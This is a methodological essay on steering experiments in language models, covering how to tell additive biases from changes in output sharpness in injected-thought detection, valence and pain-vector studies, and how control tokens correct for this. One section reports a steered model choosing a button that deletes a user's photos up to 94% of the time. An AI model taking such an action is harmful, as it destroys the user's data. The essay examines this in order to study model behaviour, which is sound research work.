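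With many questions, one can plot the change in each question's margin against its starting margin. A yes-bias gives a flat line at height c. Flattening gives a line through the origin with a slope of β − 1, here −0.75. Loss of the answer gives a line with a slope of −1, because every margin ends at the same value.

Under a mild change of temperature, all margins shrink uniformly, so the model still favors the answer that the Earth is round, but with less confidence. A slope near −1 shouldn't be reported this way, because it means the final margins no longer depend on the starting ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived this outcome for very strong steering.

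A study posted on the forum LessWrong tested 14 models using inverted questions, including "Is the Earth round?". The mean detection advantage was +0.013, but this average combined large positive and negative effects. A purely additive bias would shift detection and control questions equally, so no model would show an advantage. Flattening can produce a positive or negative advantage, depending on which kind of question starts further from zero.

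In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, the additive reading is the simplest because an additive bias would raise the detection and control margins by similar amounts wherever they started. Flattening would require a β of about 0.19 to move the detection margin from −3.96 to −0.77, and the control margin would then have to start at almost exactly −4.00 to rise by 3.22. Loss of the answer would require the control margin to start at −3.99. Hahami and colleagues don't report the controls' starting margin or test a question whose answer is yes, so these two readings remain possible.

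### Controls that look still in probability

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a wider range of control questions. In each trial, they injected a vector for one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. They began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

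By default, the injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included an explanation of how a model might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe this as identifying the injection in 39.9% of cases, but the figure is a mean probability over concepts and versions of the vectors. The probability could be about 40% for every vector, or near 100% for some and near zero for others.

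On factual questions with a clear yes or no answer, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. This does not establish that the injection affected only the detection question, because the control questions could have shifted by the same amount in log-odds with little visible change in probability. The detection question's rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of 4.4 in log-odds. If "yes" starts at one in 100,000 on a control question, the same shift raises its probability only to 0.08%.

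The next table shows how a yes-bias or a flattening large enough to explain the detection result would change the answers to each kind of question. The starting values for the factual questions are illustrative because the study reports them only as about 0% and 100%.

| Question | P("yes") before | After a yes-bias of 4.4 | After flattening to β = 0.085 | Change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.8% | 39.9% | 39.9% | +39.1 points |
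| Factual, answer no | 0.001% | 0.08% | 27% | under 0.2 points |
| Factual, answer yes | 99.999% | nearly 100% | 73% | under 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous | 50% | 99% | 50% | at most 8.0 points |

The factual questions rule out flattening as the whole explanation, because a factor that brought the detection question so close to even odds would have moved them by tens of percentage points. Only the ambiguous questions, such as "Does pineapple belong on pizza?", can rule out a yes-bias, because a question that starts near 50% is highly sensitive to an additive shift. If each of them starts near 50%, a change of 8 points corresponds to a bias of only about 0.3 logits. The inference would be weaker if the 50% were an average of some questions near 0% and others near 100%, because those would be as insensitive as the factual ones.

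A fourth group of questions complicates this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call questions such as "Do snakes have eyelids?" confusing, because the right answer is no but models often get them wrong. Answers to these questions shifted by up to 25.8 points and, under several prompts, by more than answers to the detection question. The injection therefore considerably affects answers to some unrelated questions, and a plain yes-bias doesn't explain why answers to the confusing questions shifted so much more than answers to the ambiguous ones.

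The same experiment in Llama-3.3-70B is close to an inverted question. Without the explanatory text, injection raised the probability of "yes" by 50.5 points. With the text, the model said yes 97% of the time even without an injection, and its accuracy fell to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one. They attribute the fall mostly to false positives, but false positives alone could lower accuracy only to 50%. The 97% and 37.9% figures imply that injection reduced the probability of "yes" from 97% to about 73%.

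So injection made "yes" more likely when the model was inclined to say no, and less likely when it was inclined to say yes. Neither a yes-bias nor successful detection can explain the second result. Flattening or partial loss of the answer could explain both. But flattening can't explain every case. When the prompt for Qwen-32B included a poetic text about attention, the probability of "yes" started at 47% and fell under injection, whereas flattening would have raised it toward 50%.

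Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also injected a vector computed from a model that researchers had fine-tuned into broadly harmful behaviour. The vector shifted answers to the ambiguous questions by 16.6 points on average and answers to the detection question by only 2.0, so they did not count this as detection.

### Controls with the same wording

Control questions can also mislead because they are worded so differently from the detection question. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, averaged over strengths, the rate of claimed detection among coherent replies was 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. The rate was zero for both models in the 30 or 50 trials without injection.

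They first asked 20 simple questions that should get the answer no, most of them the same as Lindsey's, with 750 steered trials per question for each model. The steered models rarely answered yes, with two exceptions. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of trials, and Llama said that snakes have eyelids in 11.2%. The fruit result probably has to do with apples, because "apple" made up 74.8% of the specific wrong concepts Qwen named when it claimed to detect a thought.

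Even without steering, the models wrongly answered "yes" to a few of these questions, so those questions serve as accidental inverted questions. Qwen said yes when asked whether it remembered previous conversations and whether a household fire can destroy a diamond, and Llama said yes to the diamond question. Under steering, Qwen answered "yes" 54.0% and 51.5% of the time, respectively, and Llama 30.1%, whereas a bias toward "yes" should have kept all three shares high.

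The two Qwen figures look like flattening. Loss of the answer may fit Llama better, because flattening alone can't take an answer from above 50% down to 30%. These three results are only suggestive. Lederman and Mahowald asked each question once without steering, so its true starting rate is unknown. The steered trials also combine all layers and strengths, including some that often produce garbled text.

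They then wrote control questions that copied the structure of the detection prompt, including the statement that something would happen on half the trials. One question included the claim that the researcher could give Qwen the feeling of having hands. Another was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. When steered at layer 30 and the highest strength, the model claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and said yes about the cow in 16.3% of coherent replies. Most of the simple questions had produced almost no "yes" answers, so they had not revealed a yes-bias specific to this kind of prompt.

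A third control showed the model a conversation with another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into the other model. At many layers, the steered models said yes about as often as they did about themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald treat the reports from those layers as unreliable and focus on settings where the gap between the two questions is large. Selecting settings by the size of a gap tends to exaggerate it. But the questions about hands and the cow offer a separate check, and at the selected settings both got fewer "yes" answers than the detection question.

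Trials in which the model denied detecting anything also provide evidence of a specific effect. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to activations at intermediate layers, to see which answer was more likely at each layer. In the middle layers, injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000, which adds 2.3 to 6.9 to the margin. The later layers suppressed most of this increase, and the final answer stayed "no". On the simple control questions, injection mostly lowered the ratio or left it unchanged.

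A bias toward "yes" would have raised the ratio on both kinds of question. Flattening would have done the same, since the model initially favors "no" on both. This result is therefore better evidence for detection than the counts of answers, and counting flips would not have revealed it. The size of the rise is uncertain, though, because an appendix to the same paper puts it at a factor of a million or more.

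### Locating the injection

A task with answers other than "yes" and "no" avoids a general shift toward "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, added the concept vector at the tokens of one, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They took the sentence number with the highest logit as the model's answer. When they injected the vector at the third layer, the model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. For injections in the second half of the network, accuracy fell to chance or below.

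Neither a yes-bias nor flattening can produce this result, because neither changes the ranking of the sentence numbers. If the vector made the model always answer with one number, such as 3, the model would be right only when the injection was in that sentence. The researchers injected into each of the ten sentences in turn, so its accuracy would be exactly 10%.

In a second task, two sentences received injections of different strengths, and the model had to identify which was stronger. Hahami and colleagues subtracted the baseline margin between "1" and "2" and checked whether the remainder had the right sign, then swapped the strengths and repeated the test. Accuracy reached 83%, where chance is 50%. The swap protects against flattening as well as bias. Suppose the baseline margin is 2 in favour of "1" and steering halves every margin. The adjusted margin is then −1 both before and after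 the swap, so its sign is correct in only one of the two tests. As with the detection question, 83% is the share of margins that moved in the right direction, which may be higher than the share of correct answers.

These tasks show that information about the injection reaches the output, but they don't show that the model would have noticed it unprompted. In the location task, the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it did detect an injected thought, so the model only had to supply the sentence number. They also found that all 32 attention heads in the layer just after the injection shifted their attention most strongly towards the altered sentence. The model may therefore name that sentence because it attracts attention whatever the question is. A suitable control would ask an unrelated question whose answer is a sentence number, such as which sentence mentions a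 bird, and check whether the answer also moves to the altered sentence. Neither of the group's two papers reports such a control.

In the fine-tuning paper, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained Llama-3.2-1B on examples of the location task, which raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also report that the ability carried over to comparing strengths, where the best average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance on that task is 50%, so the model went from well below chance to about chance on average, although it reached 100% at the best combination of layer and strength.

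Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their model to identify the injected concept from a numbered list, which they shuffled between trials. They measured how much the answer reduced uncertainty about which of the nine concepts they had injected. With the best of 24 prompts, the reduction was 1.66 bits of a possible 3.17 at the layer they examined, just before the end of the network. The model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

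A shift toward answering "yes" can't explain how a model picks the injected concept from a shuffled list, but a trace of the concept in the stored activations can. Lederman and Mahowald object that a model could use such a trace without recognizing that anything had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. In their results, information about the concept was highest under a prompt where the model detected injection no better than chance.

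### Steering during the answer

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector was still active while the model generated its answer, so it could act directly on the logits of "yes" and "no". This also offers a reply to critics who find large shifts on control questions. A vector that stays active during the answer may disturb any answer, so those shifts might result from the procedure and be weak evidence about whether the model can detect an injection.

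The reply doesn't apply to the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, where Hahami and colleagues added the vector only at the tokens of the sentence. The answers to both kinds of question still shifted by about 3.2. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token and uses them, through attention, to process later tokens, so an injection in one sentence can affect everything that follows. Control questions are therefore still needed when the vector is switched off before the answer.

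Lederman and Mahowald tested the effect of continued steering by switching the vector off at the end of the prompt. Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but from layer 50 onwards it mentioned the injected concept much less often. This suggests that continued steering affects whether the model names the concept more than whether it claims to detect one. But the vector was still active while the model read the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed it before the question, and their model's answers still shifted under suitable prompts.

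There is little reason to doubt that the yes-or-no test failed for Llama-3.1-8B, but it is less clear what the larger models are doing. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the larger models they tested detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. Singh and colleagues, whose work Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss, found that models that pass the detection test can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the text they read. If so, the models may be detecting any kind of anomaly, which is less than most people mean by introspection.

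It is also unknown whether Claude has a general shift toward "yes" that is too small to change its answers. Hahami, Sinha and Jain suggest in the fine-tuning paper that the confound may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4. But Lindsey counted the answers to his control questions without reporting their margins, so a shift of 3 could have gone unnoticed on any control question where "yes" started with a probability of one in 100,000.

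## Steering towards good or bad states and then offering a choice

Steering can shift "yes" and "no" on almost any question, which makes a model's reports about its own state hard to interpret. An experimenter can instead switch the steering off and then offer the model a choice. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) used this method to test whether language models act on states that resemble good or bad feelings. It measures a margin, but several features of the design protect this measurement against the temperature confound.

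### The zone experiment

Berg and Kaiser first built a steering vector for valence (how good or bad a state is). They had another model write 56 short first-person passages for each of four good states, such as contentment, and four bad ones, such as dread. They subtracted the average activation over the bad passages from the average over the good ones, then removed the directions along which neutral text varies most. A dose d between −1 and 1 sets the strength of steering, which is towards good states when d is positive and bad states when it is negative.

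Each session is a conversation about two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The model visits each zone six times and writes a few sentences about its experience there. Berg and Kaiser steer it during the turns about one zone, which they pick at random, and leave the other turns alone. They then switch the steering off and ask the model in which zone it will continue. The readout is the choice margin:

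m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

Each name has several tokens, so Berg and Kaiser add up the token log-probabilities for each name. A change in sharpness can reorder multi-token answers, but the risk is probably small here because both names start with the same word, whose probability cancels, and the digit is nearly certain once the model has written the letter.

Steering also changes what the model writes about a zone. At a dose of −1, one model described its visit as "downright terrifying", so it could have chosen the other zone based on that text alone. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second, fixed-text design. The model writes all twelve descriptions without steering, and the researchers then process the finished transcript again at each dose, adding the vector only at the tokens of the turns about the steered zone. The words are the same at every dose, and only the KV cache,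 which holds the model's intermediate results for each token, differs. *Improving Activation Steering* describes this persistence of steered states in the cache as a fault in long dialogues, because it degrades later replies.

In OLMo-2-32B, the model that Berg and Kaiser studied most closely, the margin rose steadily with the dose in 160 fixed-text sessions. They also ran 300 sessions in which the model wrote under steering. They isolated the effect of the cache in these sessions by subtracting the margin after reprocessing the same words without steering. The remaining effect was about as large as in the fixed-text sessions.

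They found robust effects of the cache in five of seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

### Why the average baseline matters

One session that Berg and Kaiser print in full shows why a single margin is hard to interpret. The model preferred the steered zone by 1.78 nats without steering and by 3.53 nats at a dose of 1. It chose the same zone both times. Adding 1.75 nats to the preference for the steered zone would explain the change, but so would doubling the inverse temperature β, which would raise the margin to 3.56 nats.

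Random assignment separates these explanations. In the same transcript, the other zone was equally likely to be steered, and the margin would then have started at −1.78. A push of 1.75 would have raised it to −0.03, while doubling β would have lowered it to −3.56. Over the two assignments, the average change in the margin is 1.75 for the push and zero for the doubling.

In general, if steering multiplies every margin by β and adds c, then

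average change = (β − 1) × average starting margin + c

Berg and Kaiser assign the steered zone at random, so the average starting margin is zero in expectation and only c remains. In a finite sample, though, if the starting margins had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 160 sessions would typically be off by about 0.24 nats, and doubling β would add that much to the measured effect. Random assignment also protects against the confound only if β doesn't depend on whether the steered zone was already the favourite.

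The sessions with text written under steering lack this protection, because the text moves the starting margin in the direction of the dose. Suppose the words alone give a margin of 3 at a dose of 1 and −3 at a dose of −1. If the steered cache only multiplied margins by 1.5, it would raise the margin by 1.5 at the positive dose and lower it by 1.5 at the negative one, which is the same pattern that a hidden preference for good states would produce.

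Comparing the two designs suggests that sharpness didn't change much. Berg and Kaiser ran both in the same experiment, with 40 matched sessions per model. The slopes of the hidden effect against dose were close between the designs, and differed detectably in only three models, by 11% to 16%. A large change in sharpness would have made the slopes in the steered-text design differ much more.

### Reversing the sign and the question

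The model might also respond to the disturbance itself rather than to its valence. Unusual activations could draw attention to a zone's name and make the model more likely to write it, whatever the question. Or the model might avoid any zone where its processing was disturbed. An average baseline of zero rules out neither explanation. Berg and Kaiser varied the sign of the dose and, in a further test, asked the model which zone it would rather avoid. The table shows the average change in the steered zone's margin that each explanation predicts.

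| | "Continue", positive dose | "Continue", negative dose | "Avoid", positive dose | "Avoid", negative dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The zone takes on the valence of the state | up | down | down | up |
| The output becomes sharper or flatter | none | none | none | none |
| The model names the disturbed zone | up | up | up | up |
| The model shuns the disturbed zone | down | down | up | up |

Only the effect in the first row reverses both when the sign of the dose is flipped and when the question changes from "continue" to "avoid". Every model that had shown an effect under "continue" showed the reverse effect under "avoid", and in OLMo-2-32B and Qwen2.5-32B it was considerably larger. The "avoid" question serves the same purpose as an inverted yes-or-no question.

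Berg and Kaiser combine the two questions by taking half the difference between the "continue" and "avoid" margins. This cancels any general tendency to name the steered zone. It doesn't cancel a tendency to avoid that zone, which lowers the "continue" margin and raises the "avoid" margin, so the sign of the dose has to vary too. The combined measure still scales with β.

In another test, they took text written under steering and reprocessed it with the steering vector's sign reversed, using 60 sessions per model and dose. The original and reversed caches generally had opposite effects on the margin. Their graph shows changes from the unsteered margin, so it does not by itself show, as they conclude, that negative steering in the cache can reverse the model's preference for a zone it has described favourably. If the unsteered margin is 3 and the reversed cache lowers it by 2, the model still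 prefers the same zone. The fall could also come from flattening, since the starting margins in this test are not zero on average, so the fixed-text sessions are better evidence.

### Random and unrelated directions

Berg and Kaiser repeated the fixed-text experiment with 24 random vectors of the same length as the valence vector. In OLMo-2-32B, the random vectors had much smaller effects, centred near zero. On the combined measure, the valence vector had a larger effect than the strongest random vector in all seven models. A 25th random vector would rank first in any given model only 4% of the time.

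This result also holds, though more weakly, in the two models without a robust effect on the main question. In Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the "avoid" question. In Gemma-3-27B it shrank at the largest doses, and the model tended to disfavor any steered zone.

Random vectors may be too weak a control, because they rarely correspond to anything the model represents. Berg and Kaiser therefore made vectors for three unrelated contrasts (indoor or outdoor, large or small, fast or slow) and injected them at the same length. In the five models with a robust valence effect, these vectors had smaller effects. Some moved the margin in the same direction whether the dose was positive or negative, which they interpret as a general preference against steering. A researcher who used only positive doses could have mistaken such a shift for a preference about size or speed.

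A concept vector is a fair comparison only if it conveys its concept. Berg and Kaiser checked this by asking the steered models direct questions, such as whether their surroundings were indoor or outdoor. Of the 42 shifts in the models' answers, 35 were in the intended direction.

One of these failures shows what can happen when the starting margin isn't zero. In Mistral-Small-24B, the margin of "indoor" over "outdoor" started at 4.29. It fell to 0.18 when the researchers steered towards "outdoor", but it also fell, to 2.49, when they steered towards "indoor". A push of about 1.2 in the intended direction each time would produce both numbers if combined with either a β of about 0.31 or a bias of about 3 nats towards "outdoor". The steering was active during the answer, unlike in the zone experiment. The result suggests that vectors of this length can change margins substantially in ways unrelated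 to their intended meaning.

Steering could also have damaged the models' memory of the descriptions. To test this, Berg and Kaiser asked the models to repeat the first passage about a zone word for word. Recall was about as accurate as without steering in five models, but it got worse at larger doses in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. They also ran a version without the descriptions, leaving only the zone names and empty replies. The valence vector still had a larger effect than any of the random vectors in every model except Gemma-3-27B.

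### Comparing slopes across training stages

These safeguards protect conclusions about whether the effect exists and which way it goes, but not about its size. If one model's output is twice as sharp as another's, the same preference produces a slope twice as steep. Slopes also depend on the dose scale, which Berg and Kaiser set separately for each model. A dose of 1 was 15% of the typical activation length in Gemma-3-27B and 70% in Mistral-Small-24B.

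The problem is most serious for their claim about training. They compared four stages of OLMo-2-32B: the base model, trained only to predict text; the model after supervised fine-tuning on example replies; the model after direct preference optimisation; and the final version. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. At each stage, they measured 80 sessions with the same text and vector.

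The slopes were small in the base model, larger after supervised fine-tuning and close to their final size after preference optimisation. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model comes to act on hidden valence mainly during preference optimisation. They built a separate valence vector at each training stage and found the vectors almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.995. The slopes must therefore have grown because of a change in how the model gets from the valence direction to an answer.

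That path includes sharpness. If preference optimisation multiplied all the logits by 3, the slope would triple, but the model would choose the same zone in each session as before. The effect of the descriptions, which the researchers measured without a steered cache, also grew during this stage, as we would expect from sharpening. The text in this comparison was written under steering, so the hidden effect has no zero baseline that would rule out sharpening as an explanation for its growth.

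One way to test this explanation is to count how often the model chose the steered zone at each stage, which sharpness alone would not change. Another is to divide the hidden slope by the slope for the descriptions, which would cancel a β that multiplies both. Berg and Kaiser report neither, and they do not rescale any result for sharpness. Their explanation may still be right. Sharpness only multiplies a slope, so the closer the base model's slope was to zero, the less sharpness alone can explain. But steeper slopes alone don't establish that the model acquired a preference during training.

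Another of Berg and Kaiser's comparisons is safer because it takes a ratio within one model, so the model's general sharpness scales both effects equally and cancels out. They rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones, then asked the model for its own choice. On the combined measure, the effect of steering Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering the model's own visits was 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the state mainly becomes a good or bad property of the zone, not a memory of how the model itself felt.

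### Tool calls as a discrete readout

In the same paper, Berg and Kaiser also ran an experiment with a discrete readout, using only OLMo-2-32B. They told the model that they were applying an unspecified adjustment to its processing and steered it for two turns. They then gave it three tools, one to apply the adjustment to its next reply, one to clear the adjustment, and one that only recorded a note. The model could call any of them over eight further rounds. The steering was off in the first of these and on by default afterwards. They ran 200 conversations in each condition.

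| Steering in force | Share of steered rounds in which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full dose | about 35% |
| Negative, half dose | about 21% |
| Random directions | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

These figures are easier to interpret than a slope in nats because each counts something the model did. The temperature confound can still affect them, because flattening makes rare actions, such as removing the steering, more frequent in sampled replies. If we treat each round as a single choice between removing the steering and leaving it on, a β of about 0.24 would raise the removal rate from 7% to 35%. Flattening that severe would probably garble the text, but Berg and Kaiser chose doses at which the models still wrote coherently. It should also have made the model call the other tools more often, but calls to the tool that applies steering remained rare in later rounds.

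The model did not clearly seek out good states. It applied positive steering to itself in 13.5% of conversations at the full dose, compared with 6.5% for random directions and 10% when it had experienced no steering. The difference between 13.5% and 10% could easily be chance.

This experiment is weaker than the zone experiment in one respect, because the vector was active when the model decided whether to remove it. Negative steering may have made the model write about something being wrong, and clearing an adjustment is an ordinary response to such text. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden state here.

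Steering with other unpleasant directions does not necessarily produce the same behaviour. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) used the same tools in OLMo-2-32B with a pain vector. The model removed the vector in 2% to 5% of steered rounds, compared with 7% to 9% for random directions.

### Harmful buttons

Tagliabue and colleagues mainly counted which of two buttons a model pressed. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to stop them deflecting questions about their own states, then steered them with the pain vector and described what each button would do. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete the user's photos, with 404 sampled choices per cell.

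| Alternative to deleting the photos | No steering | Random vectors | Sadness vector | Pain vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switch connected to nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Turning on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Deleting the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |

If a model almost never chooses the first of two options, flattening its choice probabilities can raise that option's share towards 50% but not beyond. Flattening alone could therefore explain the rates for random vectors but not the rates for the pain vector, so the pain vector must push the model towards the harmful button.

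The result for the 72-billion-parameter model is much less informative. The model chose to delete the photos over the inert switch 51% of the time, as severe flattening or a loss of the answer would produce. Steering cut its accuracy on 130 simple two-option questions from 100% to 76.5%, while the smaller model still scored 99.6% under steering.

The study also shows that the spread of random vectors' effects matters as well as their average. On five buttons that promised the 32-billion-parameter model relief from pain in exchange for some harm, it chose harm more often under the pain vector than under ten random vectors pooled together. For the photos button, the difference had a p-value below 0.0001. But when Tagliabue and colleagues tested 100 random vectors one by one, 22 matched or exceeded the pain vector across those five buttons. A small p-value against a pooled average shows that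 the pain vector differs from a typical random vector, but many random vectors could still have the same effect. Fewer did so for the choices in the table, where at most 5 of the 100 matched the pain vector on any one choice.

The comparison with random vectors also affects how to interpret what the model did after its first press. The 32-billion-parameter model pressed the same button again 58 percentage points more often when the first press had failed to switch off the pain vector than when it had succeeded. The gap was 52 points with random vectors, so the model was mostly responding to whether any steering was still on, rather than seeking relief from pain.

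Neither paper uses control tokens. Tagliabue and colleagues recorded the probability of each button's first token but reported only the choices. They did ask both which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter model always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. Under the pain vector, it named the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse for the same prompt.

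This is the same pattern as a model naming the disturbed zone whatever the question, except that the option here is the harmful button. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore do not interpret the choices as a preference for harm. Counting choices had shown that sharpness did not explain the 94%, but it could not distinguish a preference from a tendency to name one option. Although Berg and Kaiser measured the zone choices only as margins, those choices passed the equivalent test when the question changed to "avoid".

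## Control tokens, matched controls and rescaling: separating a preference from a change of sharpness

Berg and Kaiser could rule out a change of sharpness because they chose the steered zone at random, so the margins should average about zero before steering. Most experiments instead have a fixed target token, and its probability often starts far below that of the top token. The researcher then has to use control tokens, which the intervention should not favour, to work out how much of the target's movement a change of sharpness would explain.

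### Corrections that leave β in place

Suppose an intervention raises a target token's log-probability from −7 to −5.5, a gain of 1.5 nats, which makes the token about 4.5 times as likely. On the same prompt, four control tokens also rise, from −2, −3, −5 and −6 to −1.9, −2.6, −4.2 and −4.9, which are gains of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 nats.

The simplest correction subtracts the controls' average rise of 0.6 and leaves 0.9. This removes log Z, the term that all tokens share, but it doesn't remove β. The controls that started lower rose further, and the target started lower than any of them. If the intervention multiplies every logit by β and then adds c to the target's logit, the corrected gain is

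c + (β − 1) × (target's starting log-probability − controls' average starting log-probability)

Subtracting the mean therefore gives c exactly if the target starts level with the average control. Here it starts 3 nats lower.

Taking a margin is the same correction with a single control. The result depends heavily on which one the researcher picks:

| Correction | Gain left for the target, in nats |
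|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Margin over the control at −2 | 1.4 |
| Margin over the control at −3 | 1.1 |
| Margin over the control at −5 | 0.7 |
| Margin over the control at −6 | 0.4 |
| Subtracting the controls' mean rise | 0.9 |
| Line fitted to the controls | 0.18 |

The four margins average 0.9, because subtracting the mean gives the same result as averaging the margins. A single margin is the better choice only if the second token is a real alternative to the first and starts at a similar probability.

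Renormalising over the listed options removes the rest of the vocabulary, but the shares still depend on β. If the target and the control at −6 are the only options, the target's share rises from 27% to 35%, but flattening alone would have raised it to 32%. This matters for the method derived in *Where Paths Split* (2026) for steering a model to a chosen split between two moral preferences. A 70:30 split needs a logit difference of 0.85, which the method obtains by multiplying a difference in the activations by a scale factor k. If steering itself lowered k by a fifth, the split would be about 66:34.

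### Estimating β from the controls

The last line of the table comes from a short derivation. Before the intervention, log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Z. After a pure change of sharpness, log p′ᵢ = βzᵢ − log Z(β). Replacing zᵢ with log pᵢ + log Z gives

log p′ᵢ = β log pᵢ + κ, where κ = β log Z − log Z(β)

The constant κ is the same for every token, so if we plot each token's new log-probability against its old one, a pure change of sharpness puts all the points on a straight line with slope β. If the intervention also adds c to the target's logit, the denominator of the softmax grows, which lowers κ. The target then lies exactly c above the line that the other tokens form, even if it was already likely and its log-probability has little room to rise.

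The researcher fits a line to the control tokens by least squares, uses it to predict the target's new log-probability, and subtracts the prediction from the observed value. In the example, the slope is 0.76 and the intercept is −0.36, so the line predicts 0.76 × (−7) − 0.36 = −5.68 for the target. The observed value is −5.5. Flattening accounts for 1.32 nats of the 1.5-nat increase, and the remaining 0.18 is the specific effect.

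Even the 0.18 nat residual may be noise. There are only four controls, they lie up to 0.04 nats off the line, and the target is beyond their range. Under the usual assumptions of linear regression, the 95% prediction interval at the target extends about 0.28 nats either way, so the target could follow the same line as the controls. With twenty controls that had the same scatter and were centred on the target, the interval would shrink to about 0.10 nats either way, and a residual of 0.18 would fall outside it.

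The intercept offers a further check, because under a pure change of sharpness κ must equal −log Σⱼ pⱼ^β, summed over the whole vocabulary. A researcher who can read the full distribution can compare this value with the fitted intercept. If they differ clearly, the intervention has also pushed some tokens up or down by more than the change of sharpness explains. Because κ depends on the whole distribution, it differs between prompts, so the researcher should fit a separate line for each prompt and then average the residuals.

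This regression seems to be rare in published work on steering. The closest analysis is in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which tested whether a steering vector acted on relevant words or improved the model's predictions in some spurious way. The study recorded log-probabilities with and without steering for about 500,000 tokens from 500 web documents, then averaged the shift for each distinct token that occurred more than 20 times and looked for outliers. Most of the shifts were roughly normally distributed, but the upper tail was heavy, and the tokens whose log-probabilities rose most were mainly related to weddings.

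This analysis effectively uses the whole vocabulary as the control group. A change of sharpness affects tokens regardless of their meaning, so it can't easily explain why the outliers share a topic. It could still have contributed to the size of each shift, and plotting the shifts against the tokens' starting log-probabilities would show how much.

### Choosing control tokens

The controls should have starting log-probabilities on both sides of the target's. A target at −7 needs some controls near −5 and others near −9, so that the fitted line doesn't have to extend past the data. The controls also need enough spread to estimate the slope precisely. In the example, the standard error of β is about 0.014. If all four controls had started within 0.1 nats of their average, with the same scatter, the standard error would be about 0.28, which is more than the estimated departure of β from 1.

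Controls should also be the same kind of token as the target. If the target begins a word, punctuation marks and word endings are poor controls, because an intervention that changes formatting can change their probabilities for unrelated reasons. Controls should be about as common as the target too, because the token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified shift a token's logit by an amount that depends on its frequency. Common tokens usually have higher probabilities, so this shift would tilt the fitted line and look like a change in β. If the frequencies are matched, the shift is nearly the same for all the tokens and the intercept absorbs it.

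The hardest requirement to meet is that control tokens have no link to the target concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' measure M, which is how much more likely a token is in contexts that show the concept, is a better guide to this than intuition. A researcher can estimate M from the unsteered model and keep only tokens for which it is close to zero. "No" is usually a bad control for a "Yes" target, since most reasons to expect "Yes" to rise are also reasons to expect "No" to fall.

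It is also wise to choose the controls before looking at the results and to leave some out of the fit. If the line can't predict the tokens left out, there is no reason to trust its prediction for the target.

### How the regression fails

If the control at −6 were related to the target and the intervention raised it by an extra 0.5 nats, to −4.4, the slope would fall to 0.66 and the target's residual would become −0.25. This one contaminated control would make a slight push towards the target look like a slight push away from it. The largest absolute residual among the controls would also grow from 0.04 to 0.27 nats, which is a warning sign.

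The correction can go more badly wrong even when sharpness has not changed. In the earlier example of steering towards joy, a strength of 0.5 raised the logit of "happy" by 1, left that of "fine" unchanged and lowered that of "sad" by 0.5. If we use "fine" and "sad" as controls, the line through them has a slope of 0.51, as if the steering had severely flattened the output. The residual for "happy" is only 0.11, so the correction has removed nearly all of a real effect. The plain margin of "happy" over "fine" correctly rises by 1. A single neutral control therefore does better here than a regression that includes a biased control. Because a line fits any two points exactly, the scatter of the controls cannot reveal the problem.

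Controls may move a lot without harming the correction. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model, control tokens that share an M rise and fall together as steering gets stronger, and the intercept absorbs the movement.

The correction also assumes that one β applies to every token. The final normalisation breaks this slightly, because it adds fixed offsets that do not shrink when the divisor grows. In an answer with several tokens, β can differ between positions, so each position needs its own line. If an intervention damages the model, the slope can fall below 1 while the points scatter widely around the line, and the slope then does not represent a change in temperature.

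A researcher with access to the model's internals can estimate part of β without control tokens by holding the final normalisation divisor at its original value, as Stolfo and colleagues did, and measuring the effect again. This isolates only the rescaling in the last step and misses any sharpening or flattening of the output caused by earlier layers.

### Matching entropy or KL divergence

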